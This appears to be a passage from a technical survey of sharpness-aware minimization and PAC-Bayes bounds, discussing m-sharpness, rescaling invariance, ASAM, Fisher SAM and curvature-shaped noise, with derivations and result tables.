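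Andriushchenko and Flammarion varied the perturbation radius over several orders of magnitude, and random noise did not match SAM at any radius. The range matters because noise may do worse at a given length only because it is a weaker perturbation. Ujváry and colleagues estimate that SAM's objective adds about $\rho\,\|\nabla L_S(w)\|_2$ to the training loss, while noise of the same length adds only $\frac{\rho^2}{2k}\mathrm{tr}(H)$. Their own comparison kept the two lengths equal, so it can't rule out this explanation.

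### The whole training set and small batches

The maximum in Theorem 2 applies a single weight change to all $n$ training examples, whereas SAM lowers $m$-sharpness, which averages the maxima found separately for each batch of $m$ examples. This average is never smaller than the maximum for the full set, because each batch can have its own worst-case weight change.

The difference can be large. Suppose a network with $k$ weights fits all $n$ training examples perfectly, and changing weight $i$ by $\epsilon_i$ raises the loss on example $i$ by $\epsilon_i^2$ without affecting the other examples. A change of length $\rho$ then raises the full training loss by at most $\rho^2/n$, while the $m$-sharpness, computed on batches of $m$ examples, is $\rho^2/m$. Random noise of about the same length raises the loss by $\rho^2/k$ on average. With a million weights, 50,000 examples and batches of 128,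 $\rho^2$ is divided by 1,000,000 for noise, 50,000 for the full set and 128 for the batches.

One could extend the theorem to $m$-sharpness, since replacing the maximum with something larger keeps the bound valid. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that the extended bound would be loosest for SAM on batches of 128, the only one of the three perturbation methods that clearly helped. Although a looser upper bound does not predict a higher error, the theorem gives no reason to prefer small batches.

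Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025) later found the same pattern in finer steps in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with batches of 128, split each batch into groups of $m$ images, and computed a separate SAM step for each group.

| Images per SAM step | Test accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 78.15% | not reported |
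| 128 | 78.90% | 13.6 |
| 64 | 79.35% | 26.4 |
| 32 | 80.02% | 49.9 |
| 16 | 80.47% | 92.2 |
| 8 | 80.72% | 175.5 |

Accuracy rises with every reduction in $m$, while the extended bound gets looser. Ordinary SGD reached 78.91% with twice as many epochs, so on this network SAM was better than SGD only for $m$ below 128. Small groups are slow because the computer must process them one after another.

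Foret and colleagues benefited from this effect in their original experiments. They split each batch across eight GPUs, each of which computed its own perturbation, and noted that SAM works better when the GPUs do not synchronise these perturbations.

### What one gradient step finds

SAM's single gradient step often misses the highest loss in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared it with a 100-step search at a radius of 0.1. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with SGD, the longer search increased the loss by up to ten times as much as the single step when $m$ was 1,024. The gap tended to be smaller for small $m$, which suggested that small batches help by making the single step more accurate.

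In further training runs, SAM did not work better when it approximated the theorem's maximum more closely. Using ten ascent steps instead of one did not noticeably improve test error, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered the best $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.05.

The single step also changes which minima the objective favours. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, distinguish three kinds of sharpness and work out which minima each favours when $\rho$ is very small.

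| Sharpness | Where it measures the loss | Role | Favours minima with the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-direction | Highest point in the ball | SAM's stated objective | Largest eigenvalue |
| Ascent-direction | One gradient step of length $\rho$ away | SAM's approximation | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| Average-direction | Random points at distance $\rho$ | The PAC-Bayes bound | Trace |

An example explains the entry for ascent-direction sharpness. Suppose the curvature at a minimum is 5 in one direction and 2.5 in another. Exactly at the minimum, the gradient is zero, so SAM's step has no direction. If we move the weights very slightly along the shallower direction, the gradient points along it too, and a step of length $\rho$ raises the loss by $\frac12\rho^2\times2.5$. A step of the same length in the worst direction would raise it by $\frac12\rho^2\times5$. An optimiser that minimised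 this objective exactly could therefore stop just beside the minimum, where the objective measures only the shallower curvature.

SAM does not do this, because its update does not account for how the perturbation changes with the weights. Wen and colleagues prove that SAM with full-batch gradients lowers the largest eigenvalue, as its stated objective is meant to do. The same two curvatures show why. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $\rho=0.05$, SAM keeps overshooting the minimum in the steep direction and eventually jumps between about $+0.017$ and $-0.017$, while the displacement in the shallow direction shrinks to 0.375 times its previous size at each update. The gradient soon points almost exactly along the steepest direction, so SAM measures the largest curvature. Over many more updates, the weights drift along the surface of minima towards places where this curvature is lower.

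This may also explain why Foret and colleagues got worse test error when they put the missing derivative back. The full derivative tracks ascent-direction sharpness accurately, and so targets the wrong eigenvalue. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest another explanation, that more accurate maximisation makes the same $\rho$ effectively too large.

In the theory of Wen and colleagues, SAM first fits the data much as ordinary training does, and only then reduces sharpness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed something similar in practice. Switching from SGD to SAM for only the last 10% of training clearly improved test error, and the weights stayed in the same valley of the loss. When they started with SAM and switched to SGD within the first 70% of training on CIFAR-100, the benefit disappeared.

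### Why small batches might help

Wen and colleagues also analyse SAM with batches of a single example, and prove that it lowers the trace of the Hessian. In their setting, the network has one numerical output, so at a perfect fit the Hessian of each example's loss has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and its largest eigenvalue equals its trace. The worst-case sharpness of each example's loss, averaged over all examples, is therefore about $\frac12\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$.

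That is $k$ times the expected sharpness in the PAC-Bayes bound at SAM's noise level. So single-example SAM favours the same minima as the bound's sharpness term, but penalises the trace much more strongly. This connects SAM to the bound more closely than the original proof does. However, the result requires very small steps and a loss with a finite minimum, which excludes cross-entropy with hard labels. It also does not extend to ordinary batches, because examples in the same batch can be steep in different directions.

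Luo and colleagues obtain a result for any $m$ by studying a simplified SAM whose step is $\rho$ times the gradient, without rescaling to a fixed length. For a batch $B$ with Hessian $H_B$, the gradient after the uphill step is approximately

$$\nabla L_B+\rho H_B\nabla L_B=\nabla\!\left(L_B+\frac\rho2\|\nabla L_B\|_2^2\right).$$

The average squared length of a batch gradient is the squared length of the full gradient plus $\mathrm{tr}(V)/m$, where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. On average, simplified SAM therefore minimises

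$$L_S(w)+\frac\rho2\|\nabla L_S(w)\|_2^2+\frac{\rho}{2m}\mathrm{tr}(V).$$

The last term is absent if the uphill step uses the full training set. Near a minimum of a log-likelihood loss such as cross-entropy, $V$ is close to the Hessian, so the term approximately penalises the Hessian's trace. Reducing $m$ from 128 to 8 makes this penalty 16 times as strong. For standard SAM, Luo and colleagues find a similar dependence on $m$ but no equally simple formula.

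They also measured the trace of the gradient covariance at the end of training, which was about 572 for SGD and 198 for SAM. SAM's lower value fits the theory, but the theory holds for small learning rates and radii, and does not establish whether a larger $\rho$ could replace a smaller $m$. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) studies the role of SAM's settings with linear stability analysis, which examines which minima an algorithm can stay near.

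*VASSO* (2025), which proposes a version of SAM with less variable perturbations, disputes that gradient variance explains the benefit of small $m$. It reports experiments in which generalisation differed even though the variance was the same, and finds that a noisier gradient makes SAM generalise worse. It also suggests that smaller $m$ may not help in every problem.

The two positions may be compatible. In the derivation above, the penalty on $V$ appears because the uphill and downhill steps use the same batch, which makes $H_B$ and $\nabla L_B$ vary together. If we added independent noise to the uphill step instead, its product with $H_B$ would average to zero and leave no such penalty. Adding variance this way would bring no benefit, even if variance from sampling small batches does.

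Andriushchenko and Flammarion give an explanation that does not rely on flatness. They study a linear model $\beta^\top x$ in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, $\beta_i=w_{+,i}^2-w_{-,i}^2$. The model has more coefficients than examples, and most of the true coefficients are zero. Every example has zero gradient at a perfect fit, so their version of SAM, which omits the rescaling, leaves the weights unchanged there. This version can therefore differ from ordinary training only in which perfect fit it reaches.

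Earlier work showed that smaller starting weights lead this model to solutions with a smaller sum of absolute coefficients, which suits a problem with few non-zero coefficients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that SAM has the same effect as shrinking the starting weights by an exponential factor. The exponent is typically about $n$ times as large when SAM uses a separate perturbation for each example as when it uses one for the full set. In their experiment, full-set SAM performed about as well as ordinary gradient descent, and single-example SAM performed clearly better.

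### Flatter minima with higher test error

If low $m$-sharpness explained SAM's success, it should predict which networks generalise better. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with four networks on each dataset, all with zero training error and the same weight decay. The table shows the networks' test errors.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 1,024 | 7.14% | 29.53% |
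| SAM, batches of 1,024 | 6.80% | 28.31% |
| SGD, batches of 128 | 6.17% | 25.06% |
| SAM, batches of 128 | 5.16% | 23.61% |

They then measured $m$-sharpness with $m=128$ at radii from 0.01 to 0.64. At a given batch size, the SAM network was flatter than the SGD network and had lower test error. Large-batch SAM also reached flatter minima than small-batch SGD, but its test error was higher on both datasets. Sharpness did not rank all four networks correctly by test error at any radius.

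The theorem also contains the norm of the weights, which can differ between networks trained with the same weight decay. But accounting for the norm would not make Theorem 2 useful, because even modest differences in norm could outweigh differences in sharpness. For WideResNet-28-10 with a norm of 50, a 10% larger norm raises the complexity term by about 0.7, while the highest training error in the ball can only vary between 0 and 1.

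A linear classifier gives a simpler counterexample. Let the loss on an example be a decreasing function $\ell$ of the margin $y\,w^\top x$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The worst change of length $\rho$ lowers the margin by $\rho\|x\|_2$, so the 1-sharpness is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell\big(y_iw^\top x_i-\rho\|x_i\|_2\big)-\ell\big(y_iw^\top x_i\big)\Big].$$

Andriushchenko and Flammarion observe that $\rho\|x_i\|_2$ does not depend on $w$, and conclude that all global minimisers of the training loss are equally sharp. The formula also contains the margins, so this conclusion needs a further condition. It holds if all minimisers have the same margins on the training examples, which is the case when $\ell$ is strictly convex and the training loss attains its minimum.

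Squared error avoids this complication. At any exact fit, the worst change raises the squared error on example $i$ by $\rho^2\|x_i\|_2^2$, whatever the weights. Suppose the only training input is $(1,0)$, with correct answer 1. The weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ both fit it exactly, so they have the same 1-sharpness, $\rho^2$. But if the correct answer always equals the input's first coordinate, the second model is wrong whenever the second coordinate is not zero. A norm penalty would favour the first model, whose norm is 1, over the second, whose norm is about 5.1.

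### From a noisy network to a single one

Theorem 2 applies to the trained network itself only if noise does not lower its population loss. For a smooth population loss, the second-order expansion used earlier for the training loss gives

$$\mathbb E_\nu[L_{\mathcal D}(w+\nu)]-L_{\mathcal D}(w)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{\mathcal D}),$$

where $H_{\mathcal D}$ is the Hessian of the population loss. So $w$ does not have to minimise the population loss. The curvatures only have to add up to something positive. A convex loss always satisfies the assumption, but the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights.

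The assumption could fail for a network that has memorised wrong labels. If the memorised answers depend on precise weight values, noise in the weights could disrupt those answers and lower the population loss. SAM does not rule out such memorisation. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave 60% of the training images random labels, SAM generalised better than SGD, but later in training it began to fit the wrong labels and its test error rose.

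If the assumption failed at SAM's noise level, the numerical difference would probably be small. Luo and colleagues measured a Hessian trace of 198 after SAM. With that trace, ten million weights and $\rho=0.1$, the expansion gives a change in loss of about one ten-millionth. If the population loss had a trace of $-198$, we could add this amount to the bound and drop the assumption.

The more serious problem is that the assumption concerns the population loss, which the theorem is supposed to bound. Without this assumption, a PAC-Bayes bound on the noisy network allows an average population loss of 0.05 around $w$ and a loss of 0.5 at $w$ itself. The training data cannot rule this out. Held-out data could, but they would also bound the error at $w$ directly through Hoeffding's inequality, without PAC-Bayes. Wen and colleagues call it an open question whether the training loss, the norm and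 the trace of the Hessian can bound the error of the unperturbed network.

### What a loose bound can still suggest

Foret and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for SAM, and a bound can motivate a useful training objective even when it exceeds 1. If the complexity term is nearly the same for all the weights under consideration, minimising the bound mostly means minimising the loss in the neighbourhood, however large that term is.

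But this defence supports training with random noise better than it supports SAM. The tighter intermediate bound contains the average loss under noise, and training on that average helps much less than SAM does. SAM's success on small batches is therefore weak evidence for the reasoning behind the theorem, even if that reasoning led to SAM's discovery.

Another reply relates SAM to variational inference, a method that approximates a Bayesian posterior with a simpler distribution such as a Gaussian. It minimises

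$$\mathbb E_{v\sim Q}[L_S(v)]+\frac1n\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

where the loss is the negative log-likelihood. With a Gaussian prior centred at zero and fixed widths, the KL divergence depends on the trained weights only through $\|w\|_2^2$. The second term then acts as ordinary weight decay, which Foret and colleagues had to substitute for the square root in their bound. Ujváry and colleagues point out that both methods compute a gradient at perturbed weights, but variational inference perturbs them at random and SAM perturbs them in the worst direction. In high dimensions, SAM's objective is approximately an upper bound on the variational one.

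Their Variational SAM, which learns its perturbation sizes as variational methods do, reached 81.7% accuracy with WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.3% for SAM. They suspect that the learned perturbations became too large for SAM's linear approximation.

Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, establish a more exact connection. They replace the expected loss in the variational objective with its tightest concave upper bound, as a function of the Gaussian's mean and second moments. To construct this bound, they maximise an average over all Gaussians. An average can't exceed the highest value, and a Gaussian can concentrate around the point where that value occurs, so the average turns into a maximum. For a fixed width $\sigma$, the part of the new objective that depends on the centre $w$ is

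$$\sup_\epsilon\left[L_S(w+\epsilon)-\frac{\|\epsilon\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]+\frac{\delta'}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

where $\delta'$ sets the strength of the weight decay. A penalty on long perturbations takes the place of SAM's fixed ball. Möllenhoff and Khan prove that for every radius and weight decay in SAM there are values of $\sigma$ and $\delta'$ that give the same minimisers, provided that SAM's worst perturbation lies on the surface of the ball. They also derive a version that learns a variance for each weight, which sometimes improves on SAM's accuracy and gives uncertainty estimates comparable to those of the best Bayesian methods.

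These results give SAM's objective a Bayesian interpretation, but no new guarantee about test error. The upper bound on the expected loss is "optimal" in the sense that it is the tightest concave bound, but it can still lie far above the expected loss. The interpretation also does not make SAM's Gaussian a good approximation to a posterior. For WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the KL term in the variational objective is the 3,868 nats per image calculated earlier, whereas a uniform guess among the ten classes has a loss of 2.3 nats. Möllenhoff and Khan's equivalence concerns the exact maximum over the full training loss, so it does not explain why SAM works better on small batches.

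## Rescaled weights and noise fitted to the loss surface

SAM's ball and the Gaussians in its proof use the same scale for every weight, whatever its size. But rescaling a network's weights can leave all its predictions unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this to show that many minima that generalise well can be rescaled into arbitrarily sharp ones that make the same predictions.

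### One function at many levels of sharpness

Their argument concerns networks with ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a unit's input by a positive number $\alpha$ therefore multiplies its output by $\alpha$. This means we can multiply all the weights in one layer by $\alpha$ and divide those in the next layer by $\alpha$ without changing the function the network computes.

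The smallest example has one weight in each layer, $f(x)=w_2\max(0,w_1x)$. Suppose the only training point is $x=1$ with correct answer 1, and the loss is $\frac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Every pair of positive weights with $w_1w_2=1$ fits this point exactly and gives the same function. At each such pair, the Hessian has eigenvalues $w_1^2+w_2^2$ and 0.

| Weights | Squared norm | Largest eigenvalue | Worst-case sharpness, $\rho=0.05$ |
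|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 1)$ | 2 | 2 | 0.0026 |
| $(10,\ 0.1)$ | 100 | 100 | 0.125 |

In larger networks, the rescaling divides the curvatures within the first layer by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies those within the second by $\alpha^2$. Any minimum with some curvature therefore has an equivalent copy with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue.

Dinh and colleagues also give an argument that does not use curvature. If we shrink the first layer until its norm equals $\rho$, the ball of radius $\rho$ contains a network whose first layer is zero and whose output is constant. The maximum error in SAM's theorem is then at least that of a constant guess, however well the original network generalises. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber instead define flatness as the size of the connected region with nearly constant error. In these networks that region has infinite volume around every minimum, so their definition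 makes all minima equally flat.

### Why the bound changes too

Dinh and colleagues point out that the KL divergence does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Rescaling both $P$ and $Q$ together with the weights therefore leaves the divergence and the PAC-Bayes bound unchanged. The SAM proof instead puts equal noise on every weight of whichever copy training returns. Noise of standard deviation 0.05 changes each weight of the network $(1,1)$ by about 5%. In the network $(10,0.1)$, it changes the first weight by 0.5% and the second by 50%, which gives a different distribution over functions.

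The norm in the bound limits how much rescaling the weights can tighten it. For two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, multiplying $W_1$ by $\alpha$ and dividing $W_2$ by $\alpha$ gives a squared norm of $\alpha^2\|W_1\|_2^2+\|W_2\|_2^2/\alpha^2$, which is never less than $2\|W_1\|_2\|W_2\|_2$. Rescaling can still make the bound arbitrarily loose.

We can work out the best case for the cube-root bound, the equal-noise bound at its best noise level, which depends on $\mathrm{tr}(H)\,\|w\|_2^2$. Let $T_l$ be the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights of layer $l$. After rescaling, the product is

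$$\left(\frac{T_1}{\alpha^2}+\alpha^2T_2\right)\left(\alpha^2\|W_1\|_2^2+\frac{\|W_2\|_2^2}{\alpha^2}\right),$$

and its smallest value over all $\alpha$ is $\left(\sqrt{T_1}\,\|W_1\|_2+\sqrt{T_2}\,\|W_2\|_2\right)^2$. In the small example this is 4, which the network $(1,1)$ attains. For $(10,0.1)$ the product is about 10,000, and the bound is 13.6 times larger for the same function.

Such rescaling also happens in ordinary training. Many networks use batch normalisation, which brings each unit's input to a standard size, so the weights just before it can shrink without affecting the output. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) note in *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* that weight decay shrinks these weights and so makes the minimum sharper, although it usually improves generalisation.

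### Noise in proportion to the weights

One remedy is to choose a separate noise level for each layer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, start from a PAC-Bayes inequality without a square root. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a number $\beta$ fixed in advance, it reads

$$\mathbb E_Q[L_{\mathcal D}]\le\mathbb E_Q[L_S]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\beta}+\frac{\beta}{8n}.$$

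(They use a larger constant in the last term.) The best $\beta$ turns the last two terms into the familiar square root.

They give $P$ and $Q$ the same width $\sigma_l$ in layer $l$ and choose it after training. To second order, the layer then adds $\frac12\sigma_l^2T_l+\|W_l\|_2^2/(2\beta\sigma_l^2)$ to the bound. The best width makes this $\sqrt{T_l}\,\|W_l\|_2/\sqrt\beta$, so the layers together contribute a multiple of

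$$\sum_l\sqrt{T_l}\,\|W_l\|_2.$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues call this sum the matrix-normalised sharpness. Rescaling a layer multiplies one of its two factors and divides the other by the same number, so the sum stays the same. For two layers, the square of the sum equals the smallest value of $\mathrm{tr}(H)\,\|w\|_2^2$ found above. Separate noise levels therefore give every rescaled copy of a network the same bound as the best-scaled copy.

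This is not enough if we rescale a single hidden unit, multiplying its incoming weights by a factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. In an example by Tsuzuku and colleagues with two hidden units, rescaling one unit by a factor of ten raises the norm of the second layer from 13.2 to 86.6. They therefore also define a normalised sharpness in which the width of the noise on each weight is the product of one width for its row and one for its column. For layers with $h$ units, the number of noise widths grows with $h$ rather than $h^2$.

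The extra widths still loosen the bound, because the union bound has to cover every combination of them. Tsuzuku and colleagues let each width be any positive floating-point number, which adds about 21.5 nats per width at 32 bits. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 2,000 widths, so three such layers add 129,000 nats, enough to make the bound vacuous for 50,000 examples. With only 64 possible values per width, the three layers would add 25,000 nats.

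Adaptive SAM, or ASAM, applies the same idea to training. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, replace SAM's ball with the region

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\epsilon_i}{|w_i|}\right)^2\le\rho^2,$$

so that a weight ten times larger can move ten times as far. When we rescale the weights, the region stretches with them, and the highest loss inside it does not change. With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, ASAM reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for SAM and 81.6% for SGD with twice as many epochs.

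The bound that Kwon and colleagues prove for ASAM does not share this invariance. In practice they divide by $|w_i|+c$ instead of $|w_i|$, adding a small constant $c$ for stability. The region then contains an ordinary ball of radius $c\rho$. In their proof, they put equal noise on every weight and fit it into this ball, which gives the SAM bound with $c\rho$ in place of $\rho$. The complexity term still contains $k$ and the unscaled norm. On CIFAR-10 they used $c=0.01$ and $\rho=0.5$, so the ball has radius 0.005, a tenth of SAM's. For WideResNet-28-10 with norm 10, this raises the complexity term from 88 to 105. Reducing $c$ brings ASAM closer to exact invariance but makes the bound larger.

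### Noise shaped by the Fisher information

*Fisher SAM* measures a weight change by how much it alters the network's predicted probabilities. Its region is $\epsilon^\top F\epsilon\le\rho^2$, where the Fisher information matrix is

$$F=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p(y|x,w)}\left[\nabla\ln p(y|x,w)\,\nabla\ln p(y|x,w)^\top\right]$$

and $p(y|x,w)$ is the probability the network assigns to answer $y$. For small changes, $\epsilon^\top F\epsilon$ is proportional to the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. It therefore has the same value in any smooth system of coordinates, which covers far more than rescaling. *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) describes Fisher SAM as a special case of Riemannian SAM, which allows any local measure of distance.

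The full matrix is too large to compute in practice. *Monge SAM* (2025) notes that its size grows quadratically with the number of parameters, reaching about $10^{15}$ entries for WideResNet-28-10. Fisher SAM approximates the matrix by the squared gradient of each weight on the current batch and adds a small constant before inverting, so the method's invariance is only approximate.

Like the SAM bound, the theorem for Fisher SAM has a term of order $k$ inside the square root. The posterior's covariance is proportional to $F^{-1}$ at the trained weights, so it is unknown before training. The proof therefore covers the space of possible weights with ellipsoids and prepares one prior for each, much like the proof for Variational SAM. If the space is ten times as wide as an ellipsoid in every direction, the union bound adds about $2.3k$ nats.

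The proof also assumes that all eigenvalues of $F$ at the centres of these ellipsoids exceed some positive constant. A ReLU network that allows the rescaling of Dinh and colleagues violates this assumption, because moving along the family of equivalent weights doesn't change the predictions, so $F$ has a zero eigenvalue.

### How unequal noise lowers the dimension cost

None of these methods gets the full benefit of a flat minimum, because they either use equal noise in every direction or add a penalty to the bound for priors that match the minimum's shape. We can do better by keeping the prior isotropic and shaping only the posterior, which is allowed to depend on the training Hessian.

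Let the prior have mean $\mu_P$ and variance $s^2$ in every direction. Assume that the training loss is quadratic around $w$, with curvatures $\lambda_i\ge0$ along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and let the posterior have variance $v_i$ along eigenvector $i$. Then the expected sharpness is $\frac12\sum_i\lambda_iv_i$ and the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^k\left[\frac{v_i}{s^2}-1+\ln\frac{s^2}{v_i}\right]+\frac{\|w-\mu_P\|_2^2}{2s^2}.$$

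In the bound with $\beta$, the divergence has weight $1/\beta$. Setting the derivative with respect to $v_i$ to zero gives

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{2}+\frac1{2\beta}\left(\frac1{s^2}-\frac1{v_i}\right)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v_i=\frac1{\beta\lambda_i+1/s^2}.$$

In a completely flat direction, the posterior is as wide as the prior. In a steep one, its variance is about $1/(\beta\lambda_i)$. When we substitute these variances, the expected sharpness cancels against $v_i/s^2-1$, and the bound adds to the training loss

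$$\frac1\beta\left[\frac12\sum_{i=1}^k\ln(1+\beta s^2\lambda_i)+\frac{\|w-\mu_P\|_2^2}{2s^2}+\ln\frac1\delta\right]+\frac\beta{8n}.$$

The sum of logarithms replaces the per-weight term in the SAM bound. Suppose $\beta s^2=100$. A direction with curvature 1 then contributes 2.3 nats, and one with curvature $10^{-6}$ contributes 0.00005. In a network with 100 steep directions of curvature 1 and 999,900 flat ones of curvature $10^{-6}$, the steep directions contribute 231 nats in total and the flat ones 50.

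The effective dimension counts the directions that matter:

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{\beta s^2\lambda_i}{1+\beta s^2\lambda_i}.$$

Each steep direction of the loss surface adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension, and each flat direction adds nearly 0. In this example, the effective dimension is about 200, although the network has a million weights.

We compare equal and unequal noise on the earlier network, which has a million weights, $\|w\|_2^2=100$, zero training loss on 50,000 examples and a curvature of 1 along 100 directions. The prior has mean zero, and we choose the $s$ and $\beta$ that minimise the bound. We leave out $\ln(1/\delta)$ and the few nats that choosing $s$ and $\beta$ adds.

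| Curvature in the other directions | Bound, equal noise | Bound, unequal noise | Effective dimension | Noise length divided by $\|w\|_2$, unequal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 1,480 | 26 |
| 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 27,000 | 6.0 |
| 0.001 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 118,000 | 2.7 |

Varying the noise by direction makes the bound much tighter if the loss is nearly flat in almost all directions. But if the curvature in those nearly flat directions is 0.001, the effective dimension is larger than the number of training examples, and the bound stays vacuous.

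### What limits the gain

The last column of the table shows a serious problem. In the first row, the noise is 100 times as long as the weight vector, and the calculation assumes that the loss remains quadratic that far away. Such long noise is necessary because of the distance term $\|w-\mu_P\|_2^2/(2s^2)$. When most directions are flat, the noise has length about $s\sqrt k$, so this term is roughly

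$$\frac k2\left(\frac{\|w-\mu_P\|_2}{\text{noise length}}\right)^2.$$

With a prior centred at zero and noise with the same norm as the weight vector, the KL term is $k/2$, or 500,000 nats for a million weights. Flatness does not reduce it. Moving the prior's centre ten times closer to the trained weights would reduce it to 5,000 nats.

There is also evidence that the quadratic approximation, which uses the Hessian at the minimum, underestimates how steep the loss becomes further out. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) describes experiments in which Jules and colleagues explored the loss surface around trained minima with random motion at different temperatures. At higher temperatures, the motion reached regions with systematically larger curvature.

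Shaping the prior with the training Hessian would violate the theorem's requirement that the prior not depend on the training data. Jia and Su (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization*, face a similar problem, because their bound uses a prior that is uniform over a neighbourhood of the minimum, and the training loss defines that neighbourhood. They measure sharpness by the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher matrix. This measure also requires that no direction be completely flat, since a single zero eigenvalue makes it minus infinity.

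Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, avoid this by fixing the prior before training, with a centre $w_0$ such as the initial weights. They shape the posterior with the curvature $H_{jj}$ along each weight. Apart from constants, the complexity cost in their bound is

$$\sum_{j=1}^k\ln\max(s^2H_{jj},\,1)+\frac{\|w-w_0\|_2^2}{s^2}.$$

A weight adds to the first sum only if its curvature exceeds $1/s^2$, and Banerjee and colleagues report that few weights in their trained networks do. When they trained on more random labels, both terms grew although the training error stayed at zero. If each weight has its own prior width, weights that barely move in training can have high curvature while adding little to the bound, but those that move far should have low curvature.

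Rescaling the weights can change the KL divergence in their bound, because their prior is fixed in advance. They argue that it does not, which would be true if the prior were rescaled with the weights. Measuring curvature weight by weight can also overstate the number of steep directions. In the small network at $(1,1)$, both weights have curvature 1, but the loss is flat along the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other. Jia and Su make the same criticism of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes, whose sides are parallel to the weight axes.

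### A prior centred on a trained network

Kim and colleagues combine unequal noise with a prior scaled to the weights. They train a ResNet-18 on 45,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to obtain weights $w^*$, and use the other 5,000 to evaluate the bound. The prior may depend on $w^*$ because those 5,000 images were not used in training. They write each weight as $w_i^*(1+c_i)$ and give the relative changes $c_i$ a prior with mean zero and variance $s^2$.

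The posterior covariance of these relative changes has the form derived above:

$$\Sigma=\left(\frac{I}{s^2}+\frac{J^\top J}{\tau^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the $c_i$, and $\tau$ is an assumed noise level in the labels. The matrix $JJ^\top$ is the connectivity tangent kernel. It has one row for each output on each training image, and the number of rows limits how many directions can add to the bound. For 50,000 images and ten classes, the limit is 500,000, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights.

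If rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged, multiplying a weight by a factor multiplies the weight's derivative with respect to $c_i$ by that factor and divides the network's sensitivity to the weight by the same factor. The two changes cancel, so $J$ and the whole bound stay the same. To check this, Kim and colleagues multiplied the weights before batch normalisation by factors from 0.5 to 4. The bound on the CIFAR-10 error stayed between 9.1% and 9.2%, with a test error of 4.6%. On CIFAR-100, the bound was about 29%, with a test error of 22.5%.

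The KL divergence for CIFAR-10 was only 19 nats, which gives some indication of the spectrum. Part of the divergence depends on how much narrower the posterior is than the prior. This part is half of a sum over directions, reported as 24.7. A direction in which the posterior variance is less than a tenth of the prior variance adds at least 1.4 to the sum, so at most 17 of the millions of directions can be steep enough to narrow the posterior this much. This does not show that the loss is flat far from the minimum, because a prior centred on a trained network can be narrow.

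These values are not fully rigorous. Kim and colleagues chose $s$ and $\tau$ using the 5,000 evaluation images, although $s$ is part of the prior. Allowing for 100 candidate values would add 4.6 nats and raise the bound by only about 0.4 percentage points. They also estimated the spectrum from 100 steps of an iterative algorithm and the average error from eight draws of the weights.

Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter guarantee for the network trained on the 45,000 images. At the same 90% confidence, it adds 1.5 percentage points to the network's error on the other 5,000. If that error is also about 4.6%, the bound is 6.1%, without any measure of flatness.

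### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu take a different approach and remove the scale of the curvature altogether. For one layer with $k_l$ weights, they divide each eigenvalue of the layer's Hessian by their sum, so that the resulting fractions $p_i$ add up to 1. Rényi sharpness is the negative of the Rényi entropy of these fractions,

$$-\frac1{1-a}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{k_l}p_i^a,$$

where $a$ is a positive number other than 1. It is lowest, at $-\ln k_l$, when all curvatures are equal, and highest, at 0, when a single direction has all the curvature. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor and leaves the fractions unchanged. Rescaling a single hidden unit can change them, however.

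Zhang, Sun and Liu argue that networks generalise well when curvature is spread evenly, because then no direction is especially steep. In the derivation with unequal noise, however, the complexity term is smaller when curvature is concentrated in a few directions. Suppose 100 directions have a total curvature of 100 and $\beta s^2=100$. They contribute 231 nats to the complexity term if the curvature is spread evenly, but only 4.6 nats if it is all in one direction, even though the even spectrum has the lower Rényi sharpness. Rényi sharpness is also the same whether a layer has curvature 1,000 or 0.001 in every direction.

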